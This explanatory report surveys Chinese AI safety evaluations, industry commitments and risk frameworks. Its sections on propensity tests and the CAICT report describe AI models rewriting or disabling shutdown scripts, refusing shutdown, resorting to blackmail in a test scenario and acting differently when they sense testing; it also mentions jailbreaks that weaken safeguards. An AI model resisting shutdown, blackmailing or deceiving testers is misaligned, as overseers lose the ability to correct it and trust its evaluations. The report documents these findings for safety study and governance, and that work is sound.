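# What Chinese developers and institutes publish about frontier model safety evaluations

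## Terms, and who tests and publishes in China

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A safety evaluation tests what harm such a model could do, tends to do, or will help a user do. Several Chinese companies build models in or close to this class. Those companies, a handful of state-linked research institutes and a few independent groups publish voluntary safety pledges, risk frameworks, test reports and, since late 2026, system cards, which developers issue with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. The record is patchy, and it changed so fast in the autumn of 2026 that a description of Chinese practice that was accurate in August may be wrong by December.

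### Four kinds of test

"Safety evaluation" is a loose term for at least four different measurements. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, contains good examples of three. Concordia AI tested the model, made by the developer DeepSeek, for risks in cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

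A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do or assist serious harm. In cyber tests, Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This finding about ability does not show whether the model would do any of this unasked, or how hard a user would have to press it to help.

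A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceive or resist shutdown. In Concordia AI's tests, the same DeepSeek model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases. Fangcun AI, a group in Beijing, tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), that model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The 40% and 39% figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and testers differ. But one line of instruction cut Fangcun AI's result from 39% to 2%, so a propensity score depends on the test set-up about as much as on the model.

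Evaluation awareness can also make propensity scores less reliable, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently than it normally would. Both groups saw signs of this, and Concordia AI saw them often on a standard shutdown-resistance benchmark, so it advised caution in interpreting those results.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's refusals and filters hold when users try to get round them. Concordia AI used adaptive jailbreaks, which are attacks adjusted repeatedly in response to the model's behavior. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area.

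The remaining kind is the content safety test, which checks for output that is illegal, politically prohibited, discriminatory or otherwise barred under Chinese rules. FlagEval, a test platform from the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a clear example. The October 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that FlagEval checks whether a model's output is "harmful to the national image" or "maliciously slanders the CCP". The filing process that public chatbots in China must complete before launch relies mostly on such tests.

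The DeepSeek report shows why these should not be combined into one idea of a "safe model". Concordia AI rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best closed models and the best open ones in all five areas. But the harm a malicious user can do also depends on how easily the user can get the model to cooperate. A moderately capable model that complies under pressure may be more useful to an attacker than a more capable one that keeps refusing. Concordia AI likewise says that lower dangerous capability does not necessarily mean lower deployment risk.

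These measurements can also distort one another. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking exercise, a careless scorer will record that the model could not complete it. The low capability score then reflects the model's safeguards, and it will no longer hold once someone removes them. Concordia AI checked its logs for such refusals. Readers of a report without this check cannot rule the problem out.

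Content safety is even further from frontier safety. A model's refusal to insult the Party doesn't show whether it will write an exploit. The test sets overlap somewhat, though, so the category list matters more than the headline score. FlagEval's "safety and values" section, for example, also has items on cyberattacks and on disclosing private information.

### Open weights and guardrails

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Guardrails are the filters and instructions that a company places around a model in a deployed service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the developer's guardrails.

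A model's safety results can therefore differ considerably with and without guardrails, so a published figure means little unless readers know which version the tester used. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 12% of cases with guardrails and 40% without them. Guardrails also improved its robustness to jailbreak attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia AI found that the model with guardrails was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer, while the model without them was much more prone to breaking safety rules.

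This matters more in China than in a country where most developers keep their weights private. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces how open-weight models became prominent as Chinese labs rushed to respond to ChatGPT, many of them at first building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. By June 2026, at least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable open-weight systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI. Many users run these systems outside the company's own filtered service, so a test of that service doesn't cover what they use. The developer also can't recall the weights if a later test finds a problem.

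### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for "AI safety", "national security" and "cybersecurity"; DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives the last two as examples. Official English translations have been inconsistent. In July 2024 a major Communist Party meeting called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI, and Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) points out that the official English text used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". Party documents also speak of keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The analyst Matt Sheehan, cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, interprets that phrase as historically referring more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to how the systems behave.

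Readers of translated reports can learn very little from a title about what "safety" covers. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, described a state-led "safety benchmark" that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are confident false statements by a model. Data leaks are a security problem, while hallucinations are a reliability problem. Testing for them is useful but doesn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

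The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has a broader scope. Its 2026 programme covers code-writing models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies develop models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses the translation "safety/security" throughout. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a new version of CAICT's benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, extended it to frontier risk. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, once concluded that the benchmark had narrowed towards hallucinations, but corrected this after finding detailed tests of coding models.

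### The publishers and their ties

Nine developers matter most. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are large internet companies for which AI is one business among several. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun are younger firms that mainly build models. Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are better known by the names of their models, which are Qwen, GLM and Kimi respectively.

DeepSeek is unusual in being a subsidiary of a hedge fund, High-Flyer Capital Management, which trades by algorithm and which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded in 2015, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its ownership may soon change. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, relayed reports in October that the company was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, which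 would give Tencent, another of the nine developers, a financial interest in DeepSeek. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cautions that even commercial firms in China will often have closer government links than their counterparts elsewhere.

Of the state-linked institutes, CAICT has the most direct ties to both government and industry. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the trade body through which 17 companies made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Companies register for CAICT's tests, and CAICT issues certificates. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that commercial incentives explain much of the take-up, since a good score helps sell a product. So although CAICT is part of a ministry, it depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines,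 at least for these voluntary tests.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory gets its money from the Shanghai city government and possibly the central government. Its stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce original research, with safety as one of its lines of work. It is among the more forthcoming state-backed bodies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the laboratory has published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, and results from its own frontier risk evaluations. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs FlagEval, has a similar position in Beijing, with funding from the city government and the science ministry.

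The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up, several of which test models themselves. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, as of June 2025, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and it did not appear to have the structure to test models. Its member institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy, did the testing.

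The association's official status is also unclear. DigiChina counted eight members, some of them under ministries and all subject to state supervision, but saw no clear sign that the association was a government office. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government support credible but the exact relationship uncertain. The association's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

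Concordia AI, one of the independent groups, assessed V4 Pro 0813 for DeepSeek, which commissioned and paid for the work. Its independence from DeepSeek's management is real but limited, like that of an auditor paid by the company it audits. Concordia AI says that the two sides agreed the fee in advance, regardless of outcome, and that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests and could not revise or veto the findings. Those terms are sensible, and the report does contain unflattering numbers. Concordia AI also sells advice on AI safety, wrote its risk framework with a state-funded laboratory, and in 2024 joined CAICT in collecting examples of good safety practice.

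Fangcun AI is less closely tied to the company it tested. It describes itself as an independent third party whose core members come from Tsinghua. It told reporters that DeepSeek gave it no funding, free computing or private access, and it worked through the interface that any paying customer can use. It is harder to establish who does fund groups like this. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found that the broad donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers.

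### Four things that can happen to a result

For any given model and any given danger, the public record can end up in one of four states.

1. Named: the tester publishes the result and identifies the model, as Concordia AI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813.
2. Anonymised: the tester publishes the result and hides the model's identity. A CAICT report of November 2025 records that harmful output from a "domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% under attack, and leaves the reader to guess whose model it was.
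3. Private: the tester gives the result only to an official or a client, or a developer keeps its own result in-house.
4. Absent: nobody ran the test.

The same CAICT report, as ChinAI summarises it, names DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group but leaves most of its other results anonymous.

Outsiders have difficulty telling an unpublished test result from a test that was never run, because neither leaves a public record. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The article adds that the companies could have run tests privately. An unknown share of the 813 may therefore have been tested. SemiAnalysis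 matched published results to 31 releases, but only nine of those had results by launch day. Until results for the other 22 appeared, outsiders could not distinguish them from untested models.

For content safety, China has something like a legal duty to test. According to Concordia AI, the filing system requires a public chatbot to go through an assessment against a bank of test questions, and regulators get access to the model before release. An outsider can therefore infer that a registered chatbot has almost certainly had a content safety test, even if the result isn't public.

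No similar inference can be made about dangerous capabilities. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who has studied these rules closely, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that China's frontier AI regulation does not require regular red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government. A company that has published nothing about biological weapons may have tested thoroughly and reported to a ministry, or it may not have tested at all. Even Concordia AI, which is better placed than most to find out, described companies' public commitments rather than their internal safety practices in its review of 2024, citing limited transparency.

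## The December 2024 safety commitments and what signatories reported

Chinese developers made their main public safety commitments on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA)'s *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT drafted the short text, which contains six promises. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), called the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety, but noted that none of them are enforceable.

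### What each commitment requires

The text of the six commitments includes no penalty for breaking them, no reporting deadline and no rule for expelling a company. The preamble puts signatories under "the oversight of all stakeholders" but does not say who they are.

Signatories may still face informal pressure to comply. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argued that the industry ministry's backing, through CAICT, gives the promises weight that a private pledge would lack. He also noted that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups made recommendations and wrote a self-discipline pledge that later became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore take the 2024 text seriously as an early look at future regulation, but outsiders can't see whether this pressure leads companies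 to comply.

Under **Commitment I (safety teams)**, each signatory agrees to name a leader responsible for safety and security, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through deployment. It also agrees to take "appropriate" measures when it releases a model openly, and to set its own "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which leaves the company to decide what it needs. The clause doesn't require the company to publish the baselines.

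Under **Commitment II (model testing)**, specialist staff red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly questions of reliability. The testing would clearly cover a medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose, but the text doesn't mention help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The Chinese commitment has no phrase like "to identify severe threats", although Singer described both it and its international counterpart as promising red-teaming for that purpose. A company could keep this commitment without running any dangerous-capability evaluations, and it doesn't have to publish the results of the tests it does run.

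Under **Commitment III**, on data protection, the company commits to guarding against data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in the training data), encrypting operational data and restricting access to it, and preventing the model from leaking business secrets or users' files. This commitment does not require the company to publish anything.

**Commitment IV (infrastructure security)** covers the hardware and software that a model runs on. Signatories commit to monitoring them, running regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and keeping an incident plan that assigns responsibilities. They also commit to "report" the vulnerabilities they find, but the clause doesn't specify to whom, so an internal report would seem to be enough.

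**Commitment V, on transparency,** is the main disclosure clause. Under it, a company tells the public about its safety governance measures, its model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and potential risks. Test scores aren't listed. The company can disclose risks through model documentation or a service agreement. Because the clause sets no level of detail, a general warning in the terms of service arguably satisfies the requirement on risks.

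**Commitment VI, safety research.** Signatories agree to study risks in newer applications, including AI agents and robots, and to publish their findings. The listed risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", which is the closest the six commitments come to mentioning loss of control. A company could meet this commitment by publishing its own safety evaluations, if it counts them as research, or by publishing an academic paper about a different model.

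### Who signed

The first 17 signatories were Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360 Security Technology, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Volcano Engine, China Telecom's AI subsidiary and China Mobile. The English copy of the list uses registered company names, which makes some signatories hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". ByteDance signed only through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

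Seven of the nine main developers were therefore in from the start. Moonshot and StepFun were not.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, also gave a total of 22, so Moonshot and StepFun had apparently still not joined. The older figure was still in use in February 2026, when China Daily reported that the new International AI Safety Report had highlighted voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

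### How the text compares with Seoul

Seven months before the Chinese text appeared, 16 companies from several countries had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Both texts include commitments on red-teaming, internal responsibility for safety, information about a model's limits, and research. Singer found some of the language identical and thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. But three central parts of the Seoul text have no real equivalent in the Chinese one.

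Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders had a specific document to look for and a date by which to expect it. The signatories of China's December 2024 commitments promised to disclose "governance measures" but set no deadline.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk they would consider intolerable unless reduced. They agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and check whether a model had crossed them. Under the text, it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. The "baselines" in the Chinese Commitment I could serve the same purpose if a company wrote them that way, but no company is required to. Outsiders also can't test a baseline that a company doesn't publish.

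Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The Chinese commitments include testing before release but don't specify what a company must do if a model fails. A signatory could therefore find a serious danger, record it properly and still release the model without breaking any of the six commitments.

The Chinese document goes further than the Seoul text in some places. It has more on data and infrastructure security, and Singer drew attention to its line on open-source releases. The Seoul text covers protecting unreleased model weights, which is of limited use for a company that intends to release its weights openly. A specific promise about open release would be valuable in China, but the document's promise of "appropriate measures" is vague.

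As a possible explanation, Singer suggested that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and may have seen red lines as too restrictive, particularly after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible, and CAICT's account of Seoul fits it. In its January 2026 report, CAICT summarised the Seoul signatories' promise as completing specified tests before release, and left out both the thresholds and the promise not to deploy. The omissions may just be for brevity, since the summary is one sentence in a long survey. CAICT does know how thresholds work, because the same report recommends that developers set criteria for frontier risk and describes OpenAI's risk levels as an example. The report's accompanying Chinese example is Alibaba, which has identified compliance points for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property.

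The two texts differ less on publishing test results. Neither requires companies to publish their scores. The Seoul text comes closer because it calls for public transparency about how companies assess risk. It lets them withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the public benefit, but says they should still share that information with trusted parties such as their home governments.

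### The three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul

Zhipu, a start-up, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. The British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, said that companies "including from China" had agreed not to deploy models with unmanageable risks. According to Singer, the organisers approached other Chinese firms before the summit, and he didn't think their absence necessarily reflected a lack of interest.

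MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that an updated British government list included both, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. This brought the number of signatories to 20. Signatories were supposed to have published their frameworks by the Paris summit, which began three days after the report.

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the promised frontier safety policy by the end of 2025, on the best available count. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published policies when it updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) in December. All twelve were Seoul signatories and none was Chinese. AI Frontiers had reached the same conclusion about the Chinese companies a few months earlier. Five non-Chinese signatories, including IBM,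 Samsung and Mistral, were also missing from METR's list.

The records conflict on one point, whether Zhipu (Z.ai) has published a safety framework. *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. But in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same month, the institute reported finding no public safety framework for three companies, apparently DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

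The institute's questionnaire for companies, printed in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), probably explains the difference. One answer companies could select about their own framework was "Published & Implementation in progress", which almost exactly matches the wording of the Z.ai entry. So the first record is probably Z.ai's description of itself, and the second is what the institute's researchers found. If Z.ai had a framework in 2025, neither METR nor the institute's researchers seem to have found it.

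The situation had not clearly changed by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, named five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The index covers only some developers, so it doesn't show whether MiniMax and 01.AI had done the same. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has since written its own risk policy.

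Chinese companies may be missing less by not having these documents than the Seoul text suggests. METR found conditions for halting deployment in only nine of the twelve published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median score of about 18%, with commitments often too vague to show whether a company had kept them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that expert reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds.

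Still, the reviewers could reach that conclusion only because the companies had published those commitments, and outsiders can't assess a Chinese signatory's private risk baselines in the same way.

### What signatories disclosed in July 2025

CAICT followed up on the December 2024 commitments by asking signatories for implementation details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as references. This request was fairly ambitious, given how little the commitments require.

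The answers appeared in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and the AIIA launched around the World AI Conference. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, 18 companies disclosed something, and the site lists 43 practices. The practices fall under the six commitments and include team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response arrangements. With only 18 companies disclosing, at least four of the 22 signatories were missing from the site, possibly because some had only just joined. The report doesn't name the 18 companies, and CAICT mentions no consequence for the missing signatories.

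Concordia AI looked at the site when it opened and found brief summaries of common practices, which it called "relatively generic", and little detail about what any individual company did.

Neither CAICT's nor Concordia AI's account of the disclosures includes test results. The commitments don't call for scores, and CAICT had asked about teams, datasets and methods, so the lack of results isn't a breach. But readers who learn that a company has a red-teaming method can't tell how often the red team succeeded, or whether the company fixed the problems it found before launch.

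Elsewhere in the January 2026 report, CAICT gives examples of signatories' work that are somewhat more specific:

- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and model interfaces for flaws such as unauthorised access.
- Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for vulnerabilities.
- An Ant business reported over 98% accuracy for a system that detects face-swapping fraud in finance.

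The last example is at least quantitative, but it measures how well a security product works and is unrelated to what Ant's own language models might do. The other examples are mostly conventional cybersecurity, which Commitments III and IV cover in far more detail than dangerous capabilities.

The same report names only American models when it discusses models that resist shutdown or deceive their testers. It cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. CAICT could draw on published results for these foreign models, but it gives no comparable figure from a signatory about that signatory's own model.

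### The disputed second round

At the same conference, on 26 July 2025, CAICT led the release of a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. AI Frontiers described this as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent". Many readers would infer that DeepSeek had signed in December and then declined to sign again.

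A reader of the article replied that this was highly misleading. The reader said the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were implementing the original commitments.

The December 2024 text ends with a list of companies, but the July 2025 framework, reposted in full by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), has no such list. According to its preamble, the members of CnAISDA launching the framework are universities, laboratories and research institutes. CAICT's January 2026 report counts 22 signatories to the original commitments and gives no separate count for the framework. These documents suggest that the framework had no public signing. If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it changed its mind.

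The framework consists of seven promises, which its preamble calls a code of conduct, so "work plan" isn't quite right either. CAICT's accompanying statement is more like a plan. In it, CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice through disclosure and test verification. This wording seems to assume that the companies that signed the old text also accept the new one, but it is unclear whether they ever agreed to the additions.

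The revised text is a little stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control. Concordia AI found that the first five commitments were unchanged and that the revision added a seventh on international cooperation. The sixth now calls for companies to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent its abuse in high-risk scenarios. This could be read as covering biological or cyber misuse, but Concordia AI noted that the framework never defines the risks. The revision also removed the references to agents and robots and the phrase about "uncontrollable elements".

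The promised test verification had not become routine by January 2026. In its report that month, CAICT wrote that industry could "in future" use sandbox trials and work with third parties to make sure that companies' disclosures were true and had practical effect. The July 2025 disclosures were therefore still self-reported.

Concordia AI has since reported on two relevant steps by signatories, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. Both would fit under Commitment I, although the companies may well have had other reasons for them.

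## Written risk frameworks from Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and DeepSeek

Under the December 2024 commitments, a company sets its own risk baselines and can keep them private. Some Chinese organisations have since published methods for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 for any developer to use. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy for its own models, which draws on version 2.0 of that framework. Both documents are voluntary, and neither is part of the government's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework.

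### The Shanghai framework in six steps

The thinking behind the framework goes back at least to *Towards AI-45° Law*, a December 2024 paper. The "law" recommends that AI safety improve as fast as AI capability, which would make a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The paper also describes two kinds of threshold, a red line that marks extreme risk and a yellow line that gives early warning that a model is getting close to it. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter assurance and safety protocols.

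The framework puts these lines inside a six-step procedure.

1. **Identifying risks.** The developer lists the ways its model could contribute to severe harm. When the Shanghai laboratory applied the framework to existing models, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion.
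2. **Setting thresholds.** For each risk, the developer needs a red line and a yellow line. It makes sense to set these before testing starts, because a developer that already has the scores can choose a line just above them.
3. **Analysing.** Testers gather evidence about how the harm could happen and how much the model would contribute. AI45Lab, the project's website, lists red-teaming, benchmarks and quantitative measures among the methods, including tests under adversarial conditions.
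4. **Evaluating.** The developer compares that evidence with the thresholds. "Evaluation" is used more narrowly here than in most of the AI safety literature, where it usually means the testing itself.
5. **Mitigating.** The developer reduces the risk, for example by retraining the model, adding filters or restricting access, and then checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Governing.** Someone needs the authority to make these decisions, check them and reopen them later. AI45Lab recommends periodic re-evaluation, with a new version of the assessment each time.

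Testers are unlikely to find a danger that nobody listed in the procedure's first step. The laboratory warned in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that its list of risks may not anticipate future developments or new kinds of vulnerability.

The laboratory's test reports and the framework have separate version numbers. AI45Lab uses F1.0 and F1.5 for the test reports, and F1.5 adds newer models and benchmarks. DeepSeek's policy refers to version 2.0 of the framework.

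### E-T-C analysis and the three zones

E-T-C analysis breaks a risk into three parts. E is the deployment environment, which covers where people can use the model, who has access, what tools it can operate and what guardrails it has. T is the threat source, which could be a criminal group, a reckless user or, in a loss-of-control case, the model itself. C is the enabling capability, or what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen.

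Separating deployment environment (E), threat source (T) and enabling capability (C) makes it harder to treat a benchmark score as a complete risk assessment. A model that writes excellent exploits has a high C for cyber offence. If it runs on an isolated computer for three vetted researchers, E and T are both very favourable, and the overall risk may be small. The same score is much more worrying if anyone can download the model.

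The red and yellow lines then divide models into three zones, which Chen and colleagues define by what a developer should do next:

- **Green zone**, below the yellow line: the risk is manageable, so the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow zone**, between the lines: the developer should strengthen its safeguards and deploy the model only in a controlled way.
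- **Red zone**, past the red line: the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

A model gets a separate zone for each risk, so it can be green for cyber offence and yellow for persuasion. An overall statement that a model is "in the yellow zone" therefore omits which risks that rating applies to.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model that can help a novice with a hazardous biological task. The numbers and thresholds here are invented.

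Testers use harmless stand-in tasks to estimate that 2% of novices would succeed with only a search engine and 10% with the model's full help. The model's contribution, often called uplift, is 8 percentage points. The developer has already set the yellow line at an average uplift of 0.2 points and the red line at an average of 5 points.

In the first deployment, the model is available only through a hosted service. The company checks accounts, filters biological requests and bans people who keep trying. Testers find that 5 in 100 malicious novices get past these safeguards and receive the model's full help, while the rest get nothing useful. The average uplift is 5% of 8 points, or 0.4 points. That puts the model in the yellow zone, so the company can keep the service running but should strengthen its safeguards and control access.

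In the second deployment, the company releases the weights. Its filters and account checks no longer apply, and users can modify the model to remove any refusals it learned in training. If all of the malicious novices get full help, the average uplift is 8 points. That puts the model in the red zone, so the company shouldn't release it.

The two cases have the same capability and threat source and differ only in environment, which changes the estimated risk by a factor of 20.

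The yellow rating is also fairly fragile. If someone publishes a jailbreak that gets 70 in 100 malicious novices past the safeguards, the hosted service's average uplift rises to 5.6 points, above the red line. A developer therefore needs good safeguard tests as well as capability tests, and has to repeat them after launch.

Real assessments are less clear-cut because a novice may still lack materials, equipment or practical skill, and testers have to judge how much those obstacles would hold the person back. If they overestimate the obstacles, they can put the model in the wrong zone even when every test score is correct.

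### Who decides that a model has crossed a line?

Thresholds for cyber offence are easier to measure than those for biology or manipulation. Testers can give a model a simulated network and see whether it breaks in, which is quite close to a real attack. They can't safely do the equivalent in biology, so they rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. For manipulation, they can measure how far one conversation changes someone's mind, but the feared harm involves influence over a large population.

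Loss-of-control results are sensitive to the test set-up. In Fangcun AI's shutdown tests, adding one line of instruction would have moved a DeepSeek model across a 20% threshold.

Yellow lines are generally more practical to test than red lines because a tester can define an early warning as a score. A red line concerns an intolerable outcome, so testers don't want to wait for it to happen in order to measure it. *Towards AI-45° Law* called for scientific consensus on the nature of AI risks and where to set the boundaries. That consensus does not exist yet, so the position of each line depends partly on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

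Whoever applies the framework also decides which risk zone a model falls in. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab ran the tests, compared the results with the thresholds and announced that every model it tested was in a green or yellow zone. It published its reasoning, so outsiders could dispute the result, but they could not make a developer accept a different one. The lab itself had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

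The framework is voluntary, and for a while there was little sign that any major Chinese developer had adopted it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) still listed no safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

That had started to change by late 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists eight contributors, three from Z.ai and five from Concordia AI. Z.ai's staff have therefore helped write a framework for the kind of model the company releases. This is evidence of interest, but helping to write a framework is a much weaker step than promising to withhold a model under it. DeepSeek's December policy comes closer to such a promise.

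### DeepSeek's policy summary, and its disappearance

The primary text is a 12-page Chinese file, 《DeepSeek AI系统性风险管理政策摘要》 ("DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary"), which DeepSeek posted in the Transparency Center on its website on 3 December 2026. The fullest press account is Cheng's (2026) article for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, which also gives the file's address.

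DeepSeek published these rules on 3 December and had apparently removed the file from its Transparency Center by the next day, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The news site printed screenshots of the page from both days and relied on copies that social media users had saved. It didn't report a reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reconsidering whether to publish it. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) still presented the policy as current. The removal doesn't show that the company dropped the rules internally.

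DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It applies to models that DeepSeek offers through its website or API and to models whose weights it releases. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reported that DeepSeek defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek's examples include self-replication, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation of other AI systems. This category includes much of what Shanghai AI Lab had divided into separate areas, though Zhao doesn't list collusion between models among the examples.

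Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek also thinks risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and its deployment environment, as well as its capability.

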